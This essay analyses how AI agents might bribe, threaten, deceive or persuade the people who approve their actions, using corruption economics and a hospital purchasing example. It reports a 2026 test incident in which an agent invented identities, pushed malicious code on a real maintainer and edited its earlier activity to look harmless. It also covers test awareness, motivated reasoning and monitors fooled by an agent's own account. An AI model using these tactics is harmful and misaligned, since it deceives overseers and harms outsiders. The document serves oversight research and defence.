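Let *w* be the official's pay, *v* the pay available elsewhere, *b* the bribe and *p* the probability of detection. An honest official gets *w*. A corrupt one who escapes detection gets *w* + *b*, while one who doesn't loses both the job and the bribe and gets only *v*. Honesty is therefore at least as good as corruption if

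*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 - *p*)(*b* + *w*).

Subtracting (1 - *p*)*w* from both sides leaves *pw* ≥ *pv* + (1 - *p*)*b*, and dividing by *p* gives

*w* - *v* ≥ *b*(1 - *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the pay that the official would lose on dismissal. For a bribe of $50,000, it has to be at least this large:

| Probability of detection | Pay at risk needed to deter a $50,000 bribe |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | $950,000 |
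| 10% | $450,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 |
| 80% | $12,500 |

A manager who earns $20,000 a year more than other employers would pay, and expects to stay for ten years, has $200,000 at risk, ignoring interest. A 20% chance of detection is just enough to deter that manager. A year before retirement, the same manager has only $20,000 at risk, and the chance of detection would have to be about 71%. The calculation leaves out conscience, fines and prison, which would all lower the chance of detection needed.

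Very high pay is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested that officials buy their jobs for a fee equal to the extra pay. They would then earn no more than the market rate overall but still have a lot to lose. In theory, this would let an employer deter corruption with hardly any audits. But Olken points out that an employer who collects large entry fees has a reason to fire people without cause.

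High pay also works only if honest officials get to keep it. The manager with the $15,000 bonus takes no bribe but would lose the bonus by reporting a problem with the agent. Reporting is worth *w* - 15,000 and staying quiet is worth *pv* + (1 - *p*)*w*, so reporting is better only if *w* - *v* is more than 15,000/*p*. With a 10% chance of detection, the manager would need to have more than $150,000 at risk. If the chance were only 2%, because it is hard to prove that a busy person meant to overlook something, the manager would need more than $750,000 at risk. A larger bonus makes this worse, because each extra dollar adds one dollar to what the manager has at risk but, at a 10% chance of detection, adds ten dollars to what the manager needs to have at risk. The hospital group would do better to pay the manager well but not tie the pay to the agent's results.

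### What happened when governments cracked down

Evidence on these incentives comes from people who did much the same job as the purchasing manager. Olken's lecture describes a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when auditing was most intense. They rose again as auditing eased, but stayed 9.7% below their original level.

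Better-paid purchasing officers obtained significantly lower prices only in the later period of lighter auditing. This fits the Becker-Stigler condition quite well, because pay makes the most difference when auditing is moderate. Even a well-paid officer has too little at risk if there is almost no auditing, and very intense auditing is enough to deter a badly paid one.

In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%, so near-certain audits left most of the theft in place. Auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly things like missing receipts, which don't prove theft. The *p* in the formula is therefore better read as the chance that an official suffers for taking the bribe, which can be far lower than the chance of an inspection.

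The audits also changed the form of the corruption. They covered the accounts and the building site but not who got the work, and they made relatives of the project's head 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work, compared with other villagers. An AI agent that couldn't safely pay its manager might likewise turn to favours, such as help with reports, which an auditor checking only for suspicious payments would miss.

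Corruption can also sustain itself. Olken considers a case in which the probability of detection is one minus the share of officials who are corrupt, perhaps because corrupt colleagues don't report each other. If the bribe and the pay at risk are both $50,000, an official gains by taking the bribe only if more than half are corrupt. A temporary crackdown that pushed the share below half could have a permanent effect. For a developer with many customers, it could matter a good deal whether someone starts looking for lenient managers while they are still rare.

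### Silver or lead

An agent could combine a bribe with a threat. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, analyse such offers, taking their title from the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials, "silver or lead". Suppose that granting a favour would cost an official *c*, counting guilt and the risk of detection. The group seeking the favour offers a bribe *b* and threatens a harm *t* if the official refuses. Accepting is worth *w* + *b* - *c* and refusing is worth *w* - *t*, so the official accepts if

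*b* ≥ *c* - *t*.

If complying would cost an official $50,000, a bribe alone must be at least that much. If the briber also threatens $30,000 of harm for refusing, a $20,000 bribe is enough. An official who accepts a small bribe may therefore also have been threatened.

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the official believes the threat, so the group has to carry it out against anyone who refuses. Some officials can't accept a bribe because they are incorruptible or someone is watching them. The group pays bribes only to those who accept and bears the cost of punishing only those who don't. Suppose 60% can accept, and the group's cost for a bribe or a punishment rises with the square of the amount. The cheapest combination is then a $30,000 threat and a $20,000 bribe, which has an expected cost 40% as high as bribery alone. As the share of officials who can accept rises, the group should rely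 more on threats, because it will have to carry them out less often.

In 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats make corruption more frequent, since groups with less to gain can now afford it. Threats also drive able people out of public office by making the job worth less than it pays. An official facing such a group ends up with *w* - *t*, the wage minus the threatened harm, whether they accept the bribe or refuse it. The model covers non-violent threats too, such as smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits. The AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer used a smear, which The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes as an attempt to shame him into accepting its code.

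High pay is a less reliable defence against someone who can also make threats. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but that higher pay also exposed them to more violence from criminal groups. An AI agent that could no longer bribe its manager might likewise start looking for secrets to use as blackmail.

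Dal Bó and colleagues also examine legal immunity for officials. Where courts are weak, immunity reduces corruption because it protects honest officials from false accusations, although it protects corrupt ones too. A hospital could use a narrower version by refusing to discipline a manager on evidence that only the agent could have produced.

### A supervisor who sides with the worker

Besides setting the manager's pay, the hospital group has to decide how to reward reports. The economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem in 1986. An earlier version, Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, explains it more informally. In the model, an employer can't see how hard a worker is trying, so it hires a supervisor who can, and the worker's pay depends on the supervisor's report. In the hospital, the purchasing agent is the worker and the manager is the supervisor.

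If the supervisor and the worker can't make secret deals, the employer can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, a flat wage gives the supervisor no reason to refuse. Tirole's example is a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults, while the employer sees only that the pieces arrive. The engineer and the worker gain most if the engineer reports few faults and they share the benefit. The employer then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire the engineer.

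The employer can do better by tying the supervisor's pay to something else it can observe that is related to quality, such as customer complaints. In the hospital, this could be the number of torn gloves, as long as nurses count them and the agent can't edit the count.

The employer can also pay for honest reports, but it has to outbid the worker. If the agent can offer the manager favours worth $50,000 to suppress a piece of evidence, the reward for handing it over must exceed $50,000. In an ordinary firm, a worker won't pay more to suppress evidence than the suppression is worth to them. That limit may not help much with an AI agent, which might value escaping correction very highly and would be spending the hospital's money. Limiting the favours the agent can deliver is more useful, because it reduces the reward the hospital has to offer. For example, the hospital could cap the agent's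 orders at $20,000 or bar it from writing the manager's reports.

Rewards for reports can also tempt a supervisor to threaten to file false ones, as in Felli and Hortala-Vallve's model, so the hospital should pay only for evidence that someone else can check. This works badly when a manager has chosen not to look, because there may be no evidence to hand over. It could help if the auditor planted a suspicious order, without warning, to see whether the manager notices.

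Tirole notes that most secret rewards are not money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency in Paris and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their employees. Some falsified information to help the group they supervised get satisfactory results, because common sense seemed to require it. A manager who has worked with a helpful AI agent for three years may be similarly inclined to side with it.

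Secret deals are hard to make because neither side can ask a court to enforce them. The manager might accept the favours and still switch the agent off, or the agent might stop helping once a retraining was no longer planned. Long relationships make these deals easier to enforce, since each side can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation later. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also uses it to explain bureaucracy, since an organisation that can't trust its supervisors' judgement will rely on impersonal rules, such as sending every third alarm straight to the auditor.

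### Evidence on bribery by AI agents

There is little direct evidence that AI agents would bribe anyone, and most of it comes from simulations. The closest is *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), which puts groups of AI agents into a bribery game that researchers first designed for people. In each round, every agent receives resources, which it can put into a shared pool or offer to other agents, including a leader that can punish. Agents can also attach a note stating a request.

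In the original game, a leader who accepted a payment from a player could not punish that player in the same round. In the version for AI agents, the leader can take the money and still punish the payer, as a real manager could. Both versions also test whether transparency reduces corruption. With full transparency, everyone sees the offers and the leader's decisions, but not who made each offer. Transparency can backfire, as the title of the AI study suggests, possibly because players who see others paying bribes learn that bribery is normal.

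Games like this can show how AI agents use bribery when the game offers it as an option, but not whether an agent doing a real job would think of it. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) is somewhat closer to real institutions because it places agents in simulated governments, where they can send private messages and transfer resources. It describes these governments as stylized and warns against relying too much on automated flags of corruption.

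A third study, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), compares human auditors with AI agents that make audit judgements under pressure. Earlier research had found that human auditors yield to superiors and clients, and that career and financial incentives move them toward the client's position. The AI agents differed from people on both counts, for reasons the study doesn't explain. The Becker-Stigler condition therefore may not apply to an AI monitor, which has no salary to lose and might respond to incentives differently from a person.

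None of these three studies tests whether an agent facing correction would offer a person something to prevent it, which is the most important question for the hospital. Researchers could test this by adapting the blackmail tests of 2025, giving an agent a budget, a useful skill and an overseer who is about to retrain it, but no secret to threaten anyone with. They would also need to measure whether people accept such offers, and the gradual kind of leniency might take months to develop and would hardly show up in a short simulation.

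### Paying an AI to cooperate

People could also offer an AI something for cooperating, which makes its best alternative to rebellion more attractive. Carlsmith calls this rewarding cooperation. In the earlier example of a drastic retraining, successful deceit was worth 8 to the purchasing agent and honesty was worth 2, so deceit was better if its chance of success was above 25%. If the hospital group offers a reward worth 3 to the agent for revealing its problems, honesty is worth 5, and deceit is better only above a 62.5% chance of success.

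This assumes that the agent believes the offer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the hospital will pay, honesty is worth 3.5 and the threshold falls to about 44%. At those odds, the offer would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

Carlsmith argues that for an offer to an AI to be credible, the people making it must be able to keep it, and the AI must have enough evidence that they will. A developer can usually keep a promise about how it treats an AI on its own computers next week. A promise about the AI's treatment in ten years is harder to keep, because it may depend on governments or on the developer's survival, though legal commitments could help. The AI's need for evidence should be easier to meet if it is very capable, because it would be good at recognising the truth. But people have already made false offers to AI systems, including in experiments, and an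 AI may know this. Carlsmith suggests setting up a special channel for genuine offers and never using it to deceive.

The developer must also know what the AI wants, which is difficult if it is making the offer because the AI may be hiding its aims. The developer could save a copy of the AI and reward it later, when researchers can better identify its motives. To reduce the risk of rewarding an AI that only pretends to cooperate, Carlsmith suggests rewarding particular acts, such as reporting its own or another AI's misbehaviour, preferably with evidence that people can verify.

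The size of the reward an AI would accept depends on how easily its wants are satisfied. An AI whose aims need few resources might accept a modest reward. One that always wants more could demand a large share of the world's resources, and meeting that demand might not be worthwhile. Other AIs could also make offers. If the purchasing agent offered the monitor something for its silence, the hospital would have to offer the monitor more, which is Tirole's problem again. The reward also shouldn't weaken oversight, as it would if the agent asked for a larger spending limit.

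Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewards for weaker AIs. A superintelligence that could easily take control could also take whatever people were offering, so the offer would change little unless the AI had some other reason not to seize power. The purchasing agent is far from being able to take control easily, so a modest offer might be enough.

### Why a bargain might fail

Offers could still fail when both sides would gain from a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this for AI systems that roughly match human abilities, have conflicting goals, and are collectively strong enough to fight people. It uses a standard model of war in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Fighting destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side has a probability *p* of winning, fighting is worth *p*(1 - *d*) to it and (1 - *p*)(1 - *d*) to humanity.

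Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot. Fighting is then worth 40% of the pot to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI side between 40% and 60%. Since war always destroys something, such a split always exists if the two sides agree on the odds.

The two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split of a pot worth 1 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and each side has a reason to bluff. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

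The two sides might agree on the odds and still be unable to trust each other, because the balance of power is changing. If AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, people have reason to fear that the AIs will demand better terms later, so they might prefer to fight while they are still ahead. The AIs might foresee this and strike first. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability more dangerous than steady growth because they leave less time to adjust the terms.

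Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power, most clearly those over an off switch. An AI that agrees to a working off switch immediately becomes weaker, and may then be unable to hold people to their side of the deal. If people give up the switch first, they lose their means of holding the AI to its side. Goldstein sees a similar problem with any agreement on how far an AI may improve itself.

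Goldstein's third concern is what keeps a war limited once it has started. Human enemies often stop at lines that both sides recognise without negotiating, such as a coast or a ban on nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so it could be hard to find lines that mean the same to both sides. A small bargain could have the same problem. If the hospital promises not to change the purchasing agent's aims, the two might disagree about whether a routine software update breaks the promise.

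Goldstein proposes making bargains easier by measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and building AIs that reason more like people. He also proposes giving AIs a place in democratic institutions so that they can pursue their interests peacefully. That last proposal is risky because it would give political power to systems whose aims conflict with ours.

The model doesn't fit the purchasing agent very well, because the agent couldn't fight the hospital group and the hospital can switch it off. But the agent's weakness creates a commitment problem too. Once the agent reveals its faults, the hospital has what it wanted and could retrain the agent without paying. The agent can't sue, so it has to rely on the hospital's word or on someone else who can make the hospital keep it. A contract that places the promised reward with an outside trustee might make the offer more believable,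 if the agent had reason to trust the trustee.

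## Deceiving and persuading the people who give approval

Unlike bribery, deception gets an AI agent the approval it needs without creating an accomplice who could turn against it. A deceived manager signs in good faith and may well defend the decision when an auditor asks about it.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent wants a year's contract with a supplier that replies quickly but sells thin gloves. The contract is worth $60,000, so the manager must approve it. The agent could try *honest persuasion*, giving its true reasons along with the facts that count against the contract, such as nurses' complaints about torn gloves. It could use *selective presentation*, saying only true things but leaving out the complaints. It could lie, for example by reporting that the gloves passed a strength test that nobody ran. Or it could impersonate someone, for example by writing to the manager as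 an invented nurse who praises the gloves.

Honest persuasion leaves the manager free to refuse, and a hospital that forbade it would lose much of the benefit of having a capable agent. Even honest persuasion is risky if the agent has the wrong aim, because it can write twenty plausible arguments in the time the manager takes to check one. Selective presentation is the hardest of the four to forbid, because the manager asked for a weekly summary and every summary leaves something out.

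Training can teach a model to perform for whoever is judging it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that its model Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks so that the habits wouldn't return.

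### Relying on the agent's own account

A manager who sees only what the agent writes can be misled by any of the four methods, because the evidence against each is elsewhere. The nurses' records contain the complaints, the laboratory's files have no record of the missing test, and the hospital's staff list would show that the nurse doesn't exist. Even an honest argument may be flawed because of a fact that the agent didn't know.

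Suppose one in ten of the large orders the agent considers is bad. An honest but imperfect agent recommends 95% of the good ones and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones. Only about 1.2% of the orders it recommends are bad, so the manager can sign them with some confidence. A deceptive agent recommends every order, so 10% of its recommendations are bad, the same share the manager would get by signing orders at random.

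The two agents' written recommendations look the same. The manager can ask further questions, but the agent that made the recommendation also answers them. A good record helps only if someone other than the agent keeps it.

### The July 2026 incident

The clearest real case of an AI agent trying to influence a person's approval decision comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It had seven models try to find a protected piece of data, in 122 runs total.

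AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

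That agent was trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's *maintainers*, the volunteers or employees who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also argued with the maintainer, saying, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

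The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files for them or their AI tools to run, and left messages for other agents working on the same challenge. One member of the public was suspicious of one file and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm. But the alarm came from general network monitoring, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

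AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside it. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

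AISI found no secret aim in the agent. It deceived people because that looked like a way to finish its assigned task. This makes the incident a severe case of overstepping, since the maintainer had no authority over the agent and the agent did nothing to weaken AISI's authority over it. (In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that talk of "going rogue" hides human decisions, while the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn sees a persistent flaw in the models.) But an agent that did want to escape its overseers would need the same skills. It would have to find out who gives approval, present that person with apparent supporters, and tidy up after being challenged.

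### Did the agent think its targets were real?

In its reasoning, the agent had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had made them up for the exercise. If it had good reason to believe that, its conduct would look much less alarming. In AISI's own inquiry, published in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with different information.

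An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and reworded the parts that called real people fictional. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated responses from the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In others they stopped and asked the model what it thought.

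With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise more than half the time. But even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. But the instruction prevented attacks in the other 22 runs, which 16 facts about the victim had failed to do. At least in this test, Mythos 5 responded far more to being told "don't" than to learning that a real person would suffer. This fits quite well with Anthropic's advice to outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the setting with "You do not have internet access".

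When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave bad reasons. The researchers collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly unsound. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a planted AI, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person standing in the way had to be part of it. That assumes the attack was the intended solution, which is the point in question. In 12% of answers the model cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, although the year was in fact 2026.

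All these arguments led to the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. The researchers found no clearly unsound argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also used clearly unsound arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning the model leaned toward whichever conclusion would let it finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training favoured this kind of reasoning because it helps models complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as fairly indirect.

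It is hard to say whether a model in this state is lying, since it may have no settled belief for its words to contradict. The question matters less to an overseer than it seems to, because a sincere but biased account of the maintainer leads to the same wrong approval as a dishonest one.

A model's conduct can also differ from its answers. Six of the seven models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently carried on with the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Either way, a manager can't rely on an agent's sensible answer about an order to predict how it will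 handle the order. The agent may not mention the harm while it works, either, since explicit thoughts about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

All this evidence comes from simulations, and much of it from text that the models produced. Järviniemi and colleagues admit they can't verify such text. The finding about the model's conduct is better supported than the diagnosis of motivated reasoning, because it rests on what the model did.

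### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's inquiry and didn't play the incident down. The company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Anthropic had already been through a similar inquiry. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. It first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, regretting "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". Even with full access to its models' reasoning, Anthropic too had relied on the models' own account, and it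 took weeks of experiments to correct the mistake.

Two of those experiments are useful to anyone who has to check an agent's work. In the first, Anthropic took the evidence Mythos 5 had seen during one incident and showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The bias therefore seems to come partly from the context built up during the task and partly from the model itself, so the same model can give a useful second opinion if it starts without the first copy's reasoning.

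In the second, Anthropic asked the model about possible harm, and the model was more willing to admit it when told that no outside observer would see the answers. A human employee might do the same, but an auditor may therefore get a more flattering account than the model would give in private.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was in danger. An AI monitor that relies on the agent's own account can be misled by it, just as a manager can who reads only the weekly summary.

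### The disagreement about newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behavior was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a chance to attack an outsider who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
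| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column makes some of these scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because its long reasoning usually ran out of room before the test ended.

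Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the reason for this as the main point on which Anthropic's and AISI's reports disagree. Anthropic thinks better training is probably responsible. Its September assessment found that biased reasoning had generally fallen from one released model to the next, and that adding more safety exercises to the later stage of training reduced it further. AISI points out that the newer models are also much better at noticing when someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, while its successors did so far more often. Models that suspect this kind of test generally behave well.

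AISI and Anthropic disagree less than that suggests. AISI claims only that it can't distinguish between the two explanations, not that the training failed. Anthropic offers its own explanation as a hypothesis, and its evidence comes from a separate test of biased reasoning, which is somewhat different from attacking strangers. In Anthropic's own recreation of one incident, a task with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. That is a big improvement, but 30% is still far above the 1% and 0.3% that AISI measured for the same two models. The rates vary so much between tests that they are weak evidence of what a model would do in a hospital.

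A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without realising that anyone is judging its morals. This pushes the results the other way, because the model may attack if it thinks nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what their behavior implies for the real world. AISI advises testers to count the bad behavior anyway, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

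The difficulty is worst for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out these attacks more often than its predecessors, so newer models aren't always better behaved. But in 89% of runs it also correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

AISI's caution seems better justified on the present evidence. Awareness of tests is still rising. By Anthropic's own measure, it shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The blackmail experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested shows how someone could find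 out. Until someone runs a similar experiment on fake identities and malicious code, an overseer shouldn't assume that the newer models have stopped using them.

### How far AI can move people

The maintainer refused, but one refusal doesn't tell us how often people would. Three lines of research measure AI's influence on people more directly.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more interesting because giving away money takes more commitment than telling a researcher you have changed your mind.

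Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found what looks like the opposite in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

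The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert arguments had to wait for the topic to arise and then stay unobtrusive, so the result doesn't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weaker. It does suggest that hinting over a long period is a poor way to change a view that people already hold. The purchasing agent rarely needs to hint, because its job includes recommending suppliers. It can argue for the thin gloves at length every week and nobody will find that odd.

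Google DeepMind found that models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, a result closer to the hospital's problem because it concerns decisions. At 35%, an agent that sought five independent approvals would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one through undetected influence. There is no good reason to think that rate applies to a purchasing manager, but the calculation shows why a success rate well below half could be enough for an agent that can keep asking.

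None of this research tests trained overseers with something real at stake. A donor isn't responsible for checking the canvasser's claims, and a person chatting about economic policy won't lose a job by being wrong. Google DeepMind's figure doesn't come from people trained to catch a deceptive agent and answerable for what they approve, either. Such people would presumably be more suspicious and know more about the subject, which should lower the numbers. But the manager also has a hundred other requests that week, has found the agent right for three years, and gets most of the relevant facts from it. Those conditions could raise the numbers, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The maintainer's case is the closest to a real test, because the maintainer had real software to protect and no warning of an experiment, but it is only one case and can't be used to estimate a rate.

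An AI that deceives or persuades an approver just once could do great damage. In a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), Google DeepMind reasoned that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two accidents in response. In 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, ordinary controls let a bad change through without any deceit, so an AI that can persuade one person to make such a change doesn't need a top expert's stealth.

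### Independent checks, verified identity and time

The attempt in July failed partly because GitHub, the website that hosts the project, does not run automatic checks on a newcomer's first proposed change until a maintainer approves them. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity organisation, credits this rule with giving the reviewer a chance to catch the code. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library instead, and 15 systems installed it. AISI says that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

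An independent check can be useful even if it misses many problems. In the earlier example, 10% of the deceptive agent's recommended orders were bad. Suppose a nurse tries a sample from each supplier and notices half of the bad products. About 5% of the orders that pass both the agent and the nurse are then bad, so the test nearly halves the manager's risk of approving a bad order, which the agent's polished reports didn't reduce at all. The test works only if the agent can't choose the sample or edit the result. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a fresh copy of the agent's own model, shown only the raw invoices, might also help.

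Verifying identities guards against invented supporters. Suppose the manager thinks a glove is as likely to be good as bad, and that a nurse who tries it will praise a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 40%. Praise from three separate nurses then raises the chance the glove is good from 50% to about 89%. If the agent wrote all three messages, the chance is still 50%. A hospital can prevent this by counting only opinions sent from staff accounts the agent can't create or use. This is harder for software projects, because they welcome strangers and many honest contributors prefer not to give their names.

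Confirming that respondents are real doesn't guarantee a fair sample, however. The agent could ask twenty real nurses about a bad glove, receive about eight favourable replies, and forward the best three, all genuine, to the manager. To prevent this, the manager would have to choose the nurses, or at least see all twenty replies.

The other two defences need time. Suppose an order has a 10% chance of being bad, a bad order costs the hospital $50,000, and a day of checking catches four bad orders out of five. The check saves $4,000 on average, so it is worth doing if a day's delay costs $500. But if the agent reports that the shelves will be empty tonight, and the delay would cost $20,000, the manager should sign without checking. This gives a deceptive agent an incentive to invent emergencies, or to report real ones late. The hospital can remove that incentive by keeping two weeks of spare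 stock, so that a day's delay costs little whatever the agent reports.

Overworked reviewers make bad decisions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its staff could vet them, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. The company eventually froze all changes for about a month so they could catch up. The hospital can't stop buying gloves for a month, but it could limit how many large orders the agent may submit in a week and treat any request the purchasing manager doesn't answer as refused.

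## Hacking and other interference with monitoring systems

A manager can only take extra time over an order after learning that it needs checking. In the hospital, managers learn this mostly from the monitor's alarms. If the alarms stopped, the purchasing agent would have no need to deceive, bribe or threaten anyone.

A monitor can only assess the information it receives. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of information for overseers: a model's internal computations, the reasoning text it writes while it works, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AIs. UK AISI concludes that methods built on these sources mostly work today but depend on features of current models that are likely to erode. The hospital's monitor sees the agent's messages, orders and payments, sends alarms to the manager, and keeps a log for the auditor.

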